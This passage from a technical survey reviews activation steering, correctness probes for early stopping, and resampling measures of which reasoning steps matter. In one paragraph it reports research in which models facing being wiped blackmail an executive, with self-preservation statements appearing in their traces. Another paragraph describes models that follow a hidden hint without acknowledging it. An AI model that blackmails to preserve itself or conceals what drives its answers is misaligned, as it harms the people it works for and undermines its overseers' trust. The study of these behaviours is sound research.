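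On MATH-500, QwQ-32B used 19.3% fewer tokens with ReBalance, and its accuracy rose by 0.4 points. Encouraging the model to explore seems to contribute to accuracy. When Li and colleagues switched off the extra setting for underthinking in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 43.9% to 39.4%, and traces became only about 1% shorter.

Hou, Li and You (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*, define a region where activations should stay, and leave them alone while they are inside it. To find the region, they gave a model 300 maths questions along with the correct answers and asked for concise solutions. At paragraph breaks, the activations for these solutions clustered together, while those for ordinary traces spread out around them. Hou and colleagues compressed the activations to between 10 and 16 dimensions and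 enclosed the cluster with eight flat boundaries. When an activation z falls outside, the method moves it to the nearest point inside:

z* = argmin_u ½‖z − u‖², subject to w_m·u + b_m ≤ 0 for m = 1, …, 8

The correction is small when the activation is only just outside. On MATH-500, Qwen3-14B used 23.0% fewer tokens and gained 0.6 points. Hou and colleagues also measured time, which most of these papers do not report in detail. The average time per request fell by 24.9% to 38.4% across four models, so the intervention added less time than the shorter traces saved.

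### Building a direction by editing text

VERS begins with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models developed to explain activations in words. One model describes an activation, and the other reconstructs an activation from a description. Vitenko trained a pair on Qwen3-1.7B and applied it at 35 points in a single trace where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt. The last paragraph of each description gave a prediction of what Qwen3-1.7B would write next. Vitenko replaced this paragraph with a prediction that the solution would continue, then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions. The average difference between the two sets of activations is the steering direction N.

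Single edits had roughly the effect their wording implied. Just before a "Wait", the model's next paragraph opened with doubt 96.5% of the time. One weak edit towards continuing lowered this to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1%. For whole traces, VERS adds N at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, in proportion to the size of the activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

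On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this reduced tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. Instructing the model to be concise reduced tokens by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, VERS reduced tokens by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points, while an ordinary difference of averages reduced tokens by 20.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.45 points.

Vitenko did not test whether the descriptions need to come from real activations. Reconstructing activations from hand-written text might produce a similar direction, in which case reading the model's state would have added little. The autoencoder also captured only 30% of the variation in activations from reasoning traces, compared with 63% for web and chat text.

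Steering can also provide training data. Vitenko used VERS to generate shortened traces from Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned the same model on the shortest correct ones. Without steering, the fine-tuned model used 33.2% fewer tokens on 1,000 MATH problems and scored 0.85 points lower. On harder problems, it scored 1.44 points lower. Fine-tuning on the model's shortest correct unsteered traces reduced token use by only 0.2%. The approach matters for spillover because a company could use a steering method once to prepare training data and then serve an ordinary model.

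### How the methods compare

The table gives results for one of the larger models in each paper, plus the small model on which Vitenko built VERS. The papers use different models, token limits and numbers of samples, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Model | Tokens saved, MATH-500 | Accuracy change (points) | Harder test | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
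| Huang and colleagues: Manifold Steering | Distilled R1, 14B | 41% | 0.0 | AIME 2024 | 19% | −3.4 |
| Li and colleagues: ReBalance | QwQ-32B | 19.3% | +0.4 | AIME 2024 | 27.8% | +3.3 |
| Hu and colleagues: Reflection Steering | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.8% | −0.1 | GPQA Diamond | 21.0% | −1.5 |
| Hou and colleagues: constrained optimisation | Qwen3-14B | 23.0% | +0.6 | AIME 2025 | 17.9% | +3.3 |
| Vitenko: VERS | Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3% | −3.05 | 128 competition problems | 14.1% | −7.0 |
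| Vitenko: VERS | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% (400 other MATH problems) | −0.8 | 128 competition problems | 22.5% | −5.6 |

One year's AIME has 30 questions, so the changes that Huang et al. and Li et al. report on it each amount to one question. Hou et al. sampled every question 16 times, which makes their gain more credible.

Reruns by other researchers show how much the settings matter. Li and colleagues reported that ReBalance shortened reasoning traces by 21.5% on MATH-500 with the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1. When Hou and colleagues ran it as a baseline with its default settings, it shortened them by 7.2%. For Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, the original paper reported traces 35.4% shorter, but the rerun found them 21% longer. The unsteered model averaged 2,231 tokens in the original paper and 1,433 in the rerun, so there was less to cut. Researchers also have little incentive to tune a competitor's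 method.

### When reasoning is too short

*ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) studied the opposite problem, reasoning that is too short. Distilled R1 models were less accurate than average on their shortest traces, by about 20% on the hardest MATH questions. One would expect the shortest traces to come from easy questions and be more accurate, so the models were apparently ending their reasoning too early.

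Sun and colleagues compared reasoning traces of more than 1,000 tokens with traces of fewer than 100 to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to reasoning length. Steering towards shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in all three models they tested. On GSM8K, steering towards longer reasoning raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 10% but lowered that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a similar amount.

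They then searched for the attention heads responsible. For each head h, they averaged its contribution C_h to the activations in short traces and measured how far it pointed towards short reasoning:

score(h) = ⟨C_h, −v/‖v‖⟩

High scores were concentrated in a few attention heads in the middle layers. ThinkEdit removes the short-reasoning component from the output weights of about 2% of heads, which changes 0.1% of the model's parameters. Accuracy rose by 5.44% on short traces and by 2.43% overall. The edit is permanent, so the model needs no intervention when it runs.

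These results seem to conflict with Manifold Steering, which removed 62% of the 7-billion-parameter model's tokens on GSM8K without reducing accuracy. Much of the difference probably comes from the contrasting examples used to compute each direction. Sun and colleagues' direction leads towards traces of under 100 tokens, which may omit necessary work, while Huang and colleagues' direction leads away from prolonged hesitation. Steering towards shorter traces therefore doesn't necessarily remove waste, and the same kind of intervention can improve a model by making it reason more.

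### Where steering breaks down

Steering too strongly can damage the output even after researchers have cleaned the direction. Hu and colleagues cut token use on MATH-500 by 29.6% when they removed 70% of the reflection component. Removing all of it cut token use by only 26.5%, and 1.1% of responses fell into repetition. On competition problems, VERS at full strength made Qwen3-1.7B switch to Chinese in 37% of responses. At a strength of 2, Qwen3-235B-A22B ran out of tokens in 39% of responses.

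A more serious limit is that VERS reduces accuracy more on harder problems. On MATH-500, it did not lower Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy at level 1, but lowered it by 2.0 points at level 4 and 8.2 at level 5. Halving the steering strength recovered little of the accuracy lost on competition problems. A possible explanation is that more of the checks are needed on hard problems, although Vitenko could not rule out other harmful effects of steering.

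Li and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both report gains on AIME, which suggests that adaptive steering may work better. However, token limits complicate such comparisons. Huang and colleagues capped responses at 16,384 tokens, and their unsteered models averaged around 10,000 or more on AIME. Some traces probably reached the cap before the model gave an answer, so a method could raise accuracy just by helping the model finish within the limit.

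Steering directions derived from maths problems often shorten reasoning on other subjects, but their effect on accuracy is less reliable. Manifold Steering shortened reasoning on programming and science questions by 12% to 27% without reducing accuracy. Reflection Steering lost 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 4.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Li and colleagues found that ReBalance raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same questions from 17.1% to 21.7%. When Hou and colleagues reran the method on the same model, accuracy fell from 33.3% to 22.7% and the reasoning traces became longer.

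Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main exception is Vitenko's test on Qwen3-235B-A22B, which took the direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter model and used a fitted linear map to translate it into the larger model's activations. Researchers may therefore not need to repeat the demanding analysis for every model, though they would still need to tune the steering strength for each one. Model size does not predict token savings well. With Reflection Steering on MATH-500, Qwen3-8B saved 6.6% of its tokens, compared with 21.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 26.4% for QwQ-32B.

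## Reading correctness from hidden states to stop early

A probe can determine when a model stops reasoning without altering the reasoning before that point, whereas steering changes what the model writes. The probe uses the model's activations, also called hidden states, to estimate the probability that the latest answer in the trace is right. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the software ends the reasoning and the model answers. This leaves the weights unchanged, unlike training a model to stop with reinforcement learning. Researchers train the probe directly on right and wrong answers, unlike the value axis.

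### A probe for intermediate answers

A long trace often states several answers before the final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these intermediate answers to train probes on five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B. They started a new chunk of the trace wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the correct one. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

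The probe takes the last-layer activation e at the final token of a chunk and computes

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

where σ turns the result into a probability. Many of the best probes needed no middle layer, which reduces the formula to σ(w·e + b). A single direction in the activations was then enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

A stopping threshold is meaningful only if the probe is calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

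ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The error was 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. It was larger on questions harder than those the probe was trained on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on MATH had an error of 0.04 on GSM8K but 0.28 on AIME. A probe trained on GSM8K did little better than chance on logic puzzles, with an AUC of 0.56.

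Zhang and colleagues tested early stopping with that one model on MATH. Full reasoning scored 88.6%. Stopping when the probe's confidence reached 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and scored 88.2%, while a threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers scored about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8, using a similar number of tokens. The activations therefore helped to choose a stopping point for each question, although a fixed count is a weak baseline.

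Later work supports the basic result. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a probe that kept 98% of full accuracy with 26% fewer tokens. Fixed stopping points lost more accuracy than the probe on every dataset outside the training data. Probes may also transfer better than the first experiments suggested. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), one generic probe did about as well as probes trained for each task. *BLADE* (2026) changes the training target to whether the reasoning so far is enough for a correct answer, and combines activations from several layers.

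### Performative and genuine reasoning

How much computation a probe can save depends on how early the model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and in GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their probe predicts which of four options the model will eventually choose, whether or not that option is correct. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, so the researchers used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token when pooling the activations.

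They compared the probe with a monitor, a second language model that read the trace so far and judged whether it had settled on an answer. They call reasoning performative when the activations already predict the final answer with high confidence but the text continues as if the question were open. In genuine reasoning, the probe and the monitor become more accurate together.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how quickly the two gained accuracy over the trace. For R1, the gap between the slopes was 0.417 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that relies heavily on recall, and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gaps differed less between the tests, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

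On an MMLU question about the meaning of "New World Order", R1 went through all four options three times, although the probe had been over 90% confident from the start. On another MMLU question, about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2. The model then noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. A 90% threshold could have stopped the model before this correction.

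Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations together appeared at 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and at 4.5% in the others, so backtracking was at least partly genuine. But these steps did not consistently occur close to shifts in the probe's prediction.

With a 95% confidence threshold, early stopping on MMLU saved 68% of R1's tokens and kept 97% of its original performance. On GPQA Diamond, a lower threshold of 80% saved 50% of tokens and also kept 97% of performance. The paper's abstract instead reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond. Keeping 97% of performance still means that a model that scored 90% would drop to about 87%.

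Savings should generally be larger on easy questions. If a model can recall the answer, most of the trace comes after the answer is settled. A hard question may require intermediate results that the model has to write down first, so cutting the trace removes work it needs. Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU, the final answer became predictable later in the small distilled models' traces than in R1's. The method returns the probe's chosen option as the answer, which works for multiple choice but not for a program or a proof.

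### From fewer tokens to less time

Saving tokens does not always save time, because deciding when to stop can be slow. *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that DEER, which interrupts the model to request trial answers, reduced Qwen3-4B's tokens on GSM8K by 32% but made the run 48% slower. The paper's own method, developed at Tencent, is designed to avoid these interruptions.

SpecExit builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The draft model already works from the large model's hidden states. SpecExit has it also output confidence, progress through the reasoning and the number of reasoning tokens remaining, so the stopping signal comes from a computation that would run anyway.

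To create training labels, Yang and colleagues closed complete traces after each paragraph and looked for the earliest point that produced the same answer as the full trace. During use, they smooth each signal s:

x_t = 0.1·s_t + 0.9·x_(t−1)

A sudden jump from 0.5 to 1.0 raises the smoothed value only to 0.55. The model stops at a paragraph break if all three signals pass their thresholds. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 86.3% with smoothing and 80.4% without it.

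The table compares SpecExit with EAGLE-3, a speculative decoder without early stopping.

| Model | Test | Change in tokens | Change in running time | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 8B | GSM8K | −66% | −59% | −4.0 |
| Distilled R1, 8B | MATH-500 | −68% | −41% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | −54% | −46% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | −28% | −7% | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA Diamond | −22% | −35% | +1.0 |
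| Qwen3-4B | AIME | −10% | +10% | +10.0 |

The paper's headline speedup of 2.5 times comes from the first row, which also has the largest loss of accuracy. On AIME, the model wrote fewer tokens but took longer. The ten-point accuracy gain on AIME is probably mostly noise, because the exam has so few questions.

### Comparison with confidence and entropy rules

A probe needs access to activations and labelled training data. Confidence rules need neither. DEER asks for a trial answer at words such as "Wait" and averages the model's highest token probabilities across the answer's l tokens:

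C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_l)^(1/l)

An answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 gets a confidence score of about 0.95. Entropy rules are similar, but they stop the reasoning when the probability is concentrated on a few candidate tokens. Both methods use token statistics, so they count as interpretability only under a broad definition.

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested these rules and the probe of Zhang and colleagues on mode selection, where a system decides at the outset whether the model should reason. No method was best in every test. On the 2025 AIME, the probe had the highest AUC for a 1.5-billion-parameter model (0.722), but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. With the larger model, the probe's calibration error was lower than DEER's on MATH-500 (0.128 against 0.192) but much higher on AIME (0.401 against 0.145). The comparison somewhat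 disadvantages the probe, which needs an intermediate answer to assess and had none here.

In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) studied stopping partway through a trace. They included a baseline that most papers omit, which gives every question the same token budget. They also trained a stopping rule on provisional answers, obtained by interrupting the model at set points. In one example, Qwen3-32B wrote 1,060 reasoning tokens on a problem about two people's ages. Its provisional answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109, and it reached the right answer, 109, after 512 tokens.

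Each rule had to pass a statistical test limiting how many questions it could get wrong that full reasoning would have answered correctly. With the limit at 5% of questions, the fixed budget saved 33.6% of Qwen3-32B's tokens on GSM8K, and the trained rule saved 17.0 percentage points more. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the trained rule saved 14.3 percentage points less than the fixed budget. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the trained rule saved an average of 22.7%, close to the fixed budget's 20.5%. A fixed token budget might therefore achieve part of the saving reported in *Reasoning Theater*.

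A rule that checks for repetition can achieve savings similar to a probe's. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* combines a detector of repeated reasoning with a check of the answer. The method saved an average of 26.2% of tokens across five models while preserving accuracy, close to the 24% that Zhang and colleagues saved on one model, though the tests were different.

The gains from any stopping rule are also limited. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) considers an ideal rule that knows the correct answer and stops each trace at its best point. This rule would save 39% of tokens but raise accuracy by only 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. None of the 44 practical configurations tested on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. At least for these models, early stopping mainly saves tokens.

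Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* that models sometimes keep reasoning in the visible answer after their reasoning section is closed. Tan and colleagues saw something similar when they told a 32-billion-parameter model to skip reasoning on MATH-500. It wrote 3,550 tokens on average, slightly more than the 3,462 it wrote when reasoning normally.

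### What the probe may be detecting

A correctness probe, like the probe that predicts trace length, may score well just by detecting how difficult the question is. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe's accuracy within each difficulty group stayed nearly constant as the trace grew, and was higher for easy problems.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this explanation on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of each response to a logic question, excluding responses that had already stated an answer by then. Because the probe always read the same number of tokens, length could not help it. It reached an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

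Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added features such as prompt length and proof depth to the baseline. The AUC was 0.681 for this baseline, 0.683 for the hidden states and 0.734 for both together. The combined gain of 0.053 over the baseline had a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it could be zero.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out difficulty as an explanation. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it was detecting more than difficulty. However, a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%. Most of the probe's success came from pairs in which the wrong answer would arrive sooner, which suggests that it was partly detecting how soon the answer would arrive. The strongest results come from one model and one kind of puzzle, and the same comparison on GSM8K was inconclusive.

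The advantage of probes over text features was also small in ordinary reasoning models. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier 11 features of the text, including sentence length and the frequency of backtracking. Its AUC was 0.78 on traces from Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on those from Qwen3-8B. A probe reached 0.81 on both, a real improvement but smaller than the 0.05 margin they had set in advance. In the larger model, the probe also gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the failed traces in which a single step had made recovery unlikely. Such traces are a particular risk for early stopping because the probe rates them as sound.

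Completeness is another possible confound. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward responses from GRPO training. Some features separated the two groups well. But the high-reward responses were also much longer, and 99% of them boxed their final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward responses. A classifier using only length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section had an AUC of 0.70, and a text classifier reached 0.75 on held-out responses. The apparent features of good reasoning may therefore largely reflect whether the solution was finished. The study was small and ran each experiment only once.

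Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by applying their probe only where the trace contained an answer. A probe that detects completeness could still save tokens, because a finished solution is often a sensible place to stop, but it would be equally likely to stop at one with a wrong answer.

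## Measuring which reasoning steps matter

Early stopping can only remove the end of a trace. Removing a needless step from the middle of a trace, or rewarding the step that solved the problem, requires a measure of how much each step contributes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) proposed three such measures. One needs only the text the model generates, and the other two use its attention.

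"Thought Anchors" studied the 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on ten MATH problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. It used one correct and one incorrect trace per problem, and the 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories, including planning, recalling facts, computation, self-checking and managing uncertainty, which includes backtracking.

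### Resampling a sentence

A simple way to test whether a sentence matters is to interrupt the model just before and just after it, force an answer each time, and compare the answers. By this test, sentences that carry out calculations matter most, but the test undervalues sentences that state a plan. A model that has just chosen the right method still can't answer correctly until it has done the calculation, so its forced answers before and after the plan may be equally wrong.

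Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. They generated 100 rollouts from each sentence position, where a rollout is a continuation that runs to a final answer. For a sentence S, they compared the rollouts that follow S with rollouts that start just before it, in which the model writes some other sentence T instead. T often means the same as S, in which case the comparison reveals little. They kept only the rollouts in which T had a different meaning, according to a separate model that scores the similarity of sentences. The counterfactual importance of S is

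importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T replaces S, T ≉ S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

Suppose the final answers split 50/50 between two options without the sentence and 90/10 with it. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A sentence that leaves the split unchanged scores 0.

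By this measure, planning and uncertainty management mattered most, ahead of computation and fact recall. The order was similar in an 8-billion-parameter distilled R1. The measure becomes unreliable at points where the model nearly always writes the same thing, because few of the 100 rollouts then contain a different sentence.

### One correction in detail

In one of the ten problems, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five hexadecimal digits is four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero does not count.

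The share of rollouts that reach the correct answer declines steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 12, which begins with "But wait", the model proposes checking the result. In sentence 13, it suggests converting the number to decimal first, and the share then rises sharply. The model calculates that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and therefore needs 19 bits. This conflicts with its earlier answer, so it repeats the calculation and eventually attributes the difference to leading zeros.

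Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, but forcing an immediate answer does not detect its importance. The example also supports the earlier evidence that "wait" is a poor guide to useful reasoning, since the expression of doubt did not improve the model's chances until a new plan followed it. Even a relevant plan could fail. In one alternative sampled in place of sentence 13, the model wrote that the first digit is 0110 in binary but still reached a wrong answer.

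### Receiver heads and attention suppression

For the second measure, Bogdan and colleagues calculated how much attention each sentence receives, in every attention head, from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The researchers call these receiver heads and identified them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values stand far above the rest. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so the role is fairly stable across problems.

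Receiver heads attend most to planning, uncertainty management and self-checking, and little to computation. To test whether these heads matter, the researchers switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they chose the heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37.3% when they chose control heads from the same layers. With 256 heads, the gap was only about four points and could easily be chance, so the evidence that receiver heads have a special role comes from switching off more than a quarter of the model's heads. Receiver heads focused more sharply in the 14-billion-parameter model than the corresponding heads did in its base model, but the 8-billion-parameter model showed no such difference.

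Attention suppression, the third measure, tests the link between two particular sentences. It blocks attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and measures how much the predicted probabilities of later tokens change. Suppression is meant to isolate a sentence's direct effect, whereas resampling captures its total effect, including effects that pass through the sentences in between. In the hexadecimal problem, suppression linked the doubt in sentence 12 to the conflicting result in sentence 43 and to the explanation in sentence 66. Some of the measured change may be an artefact, because a model never normally runs with a sentence blocked out.

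The three measures agree only weakly. The average rank correlation with resampling was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for suppression, and the correlation between the two attention measures was 0.19. Nearly all of the 20 traces showed positive correlations, so the measures share some signal. Bogdan and colleagues add that resampling is noisy and that the measures capture different aspects of influence. Still, correlations this low make one measure a poor substitute for another for picking out individual sentences. For example, receiver heads attend heavily to self-checking sentences, but these sentences have low counterfactual importance. A sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it can receive.

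### The cost of resampling

Resampling a trace of about 144 sentences, with 100 rollouts per sentence, takes about 14,400 rollouts. If the trace is 4,208 tokens long and the average rollout starts halfway through, the rollouts total about 30 million tokens, or roughly 7,200 times the length of the trace. Receiver-head scores take much less computation because the model computes attention anyway. Methods for compressing the key-value cache also use attention to decide which tokens to keep.

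Other researchers have looked for estimates that need less computation. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete each step in turn and measure how the probability of the existing text changes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) estimates each step's importance by intervening on the model's parameters, for use in training.

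### Ideas that come back

When a sentence is deleted, the model may express the same idea later. If a decimal conversion is missing from sentence 13, for example, the model may introduce it ten sentences later and reach the same answer. Resampling would then give sentence 13 a low score even if the answer depended on the conversion. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to redundancy in the traces.

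Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this by resampling repeatedly. They replace a sentence, let the model continue and look for the closest match to the original sentence in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that point. The number of rounds before the idea stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate a stricter importance score, which they call counterfactual++, from only those rollouts in which the idea never returns:

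importance⁺⁺(S_i) = D_KL[ p(answer | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(answer | S_i) ]

The only change from the earlier formula is that every later sentence T_j, not just the immediate replacement, must differ in meaning from S_i. One drawback is that rollouts in which a persistent idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. For example, they may be shorter, which gives the idea fewer chances to reappear.

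Macar and colleagues used the method on a safety question, in a scenario where a model that handles company email learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four open models, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail. Some contained statements about self-preservation, which a reader might take for the motive. These statements disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Plans to use the affair had a larger effect. The original measure had given all categories similar scores, so the stricter version changed the conclusion. It also takes more compute, which Macar and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

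They also found cases in which no single sentence accounts for much of the influence. They gave the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that adopted the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied progressively longer portions of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The share of rollouts ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. Ranking individual steps would miss most of such an effect.

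### Importance as advantage

KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. In the earlier example, a sentence that moves the correct answer from 50% to 10% also scores 0.51, the same as one that moves it to 90%. The divergence can also be large when only the probabilities of the wrong answers change. Suppose the correct answer stays at 50% while one wrong answer falls from 40% to 10% and another rises from 10% to 40%. The divergence is about 0.42 nats, even though the model is just as likely to be right as before.

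Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, propose measuring a step's importance by its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that a rollout from the existing text s earns a reward of 1, and Q(s, a) is that probability after adding step a. A rollout can earn the reward either by reaching the correct answer or by matching the original trace's answer. Du and colleagues mostly use the second version, which they call self-advantage, because it shows what led the model to its answer, right or wrong.

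Advantage is closely related to the comparison in *Thought Anchors*. Let π be the probability that the model writes step a at this point, and let Q′ be the average chance of success after any other step. Then

V(s) = π · Q(s, a) + (1 − π) · Q′

and subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives

A(s, a) = (1 − π) · (Q(s, a) − Q′)

The second factor is the difference in success rate between having the step and having something else in its place. If success is 90% with the step and 50% without it, the difference is 0.4. If the model would write the step 75% of the time anyway, V is 0.8 and the advantage is only 0.1. Advantage is therefore small for a step that was already likely to appear. In the proof, two steps are the same only if their wording is identical, but Bogdan and colleagues compare meanings, so the relation is only approximate for their measure.

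Developers can't safely delete every step with zero advantage. A calculation may be essential to the answer and still have zero advantage, because the model was certain to perform it.

### How often a step changes the outcome

Du and colleagues used problems from six maths benchmarks to generate 1,800 responses from each of three Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. They also generated a smaller set from the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking mode on. They took 50 rollouts from each step and called a step consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1.

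Fifty rollouts are too few to detect such a change from a single step. In the worst case, comparing two sets of 50 can reliably detect only a change of 0.28 or more, and detecting a change of 0.1 takes about 392 rollouts per step. By the same formula, the 100 rollouts in *Thought Anchors* can detect a change of about 0.2. Du and colleagues addressed this by assuming that the probability stays level for stretches of a trace and then jumps, which let them pool the rollouts from all the steps on either side of a jump. The assumption mostly holds, but in simulations the method often attributed a gradual rise to a single step.

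Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of steps in the smallest model with thinking off and about 0.5% with thinking on. With thinking on, computation and uncertainty management steps were the most likely to be consequential in correct responses. This agrees with *Thought Anchors* about uncertainty management but not about computation. The two papers used different models, problems and definitions of a step, so the ranking of categories is less certain than the finding that few steps matter.

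In that model, 61% of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards when thinking was on, compared with 24% when it was off. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model effectively solves problems before the response begins. But their rollouts include all the reasoning that follows, so a high initial probability of a correct answer may only mean that the model reliably works it out, whichever route it takes.

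### Judging importance by reading

Researchers need thousands of rollouts to find the important steps because readers can't spot them. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem in which the model suspects an error in two steps that read much alike. The first time, it considers the problem setup, and the probability of its final answer does not change. The second time, it considers the coordinates of one point, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%.

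They tested this systematically by giving four language models the question, the reference answer and the full response, and asking them to rate the advantage of each step. They scored each model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the model ranks consequential steps above the rest. Random guessing scores about 0.02. The labels are noisy estimates, so the realistic ceiling was about 0.6 rather than 1. The best model scored one-ninth of that ceiling.

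Training models specifically for the task helped, but unevenly. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with a correct one. Part of the difference may come from wrong responses that end with an abrupt answer, which is easy to spot. The important steps in correct solutions were the hardest to identify from the text, although they would be the most useful to reward.

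People do poorly on a related task. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) reports a test in which 80 participants chose which of four earlier sentences would change a later sentence if removed. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the test measured influence on one later sentence rather than on the answer, and the problems were easy enough for the models to solve every time. In one question, the influential sentence was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, and a reader who misses the influence of such a remark might still identify the key step in a hard solution.

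### What reinforcement learning already estimates

When the reward is a correct answer, the advantage in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* is the same quantity that reinforcement learning uses for credit assignment. PPO estimates this quantity with a network, which Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) replaced with rollouts in *VinePPO*. They restart the model from the text before and after each step, nine times by default, and subtract the success rate before the step from the success rate after it. This is effectively resampling, published eight months before *Thought Anchors*. They also found that most steps have little or no advantage, and that PPO's network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps for most of training.

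Step advantages also have a simple relation to GRPO. Each one is the success probability after a step minus the probability before it, so the intermediate values cancel when they are added up:

A₁ + A₂ + … + A_n = r − V(question)

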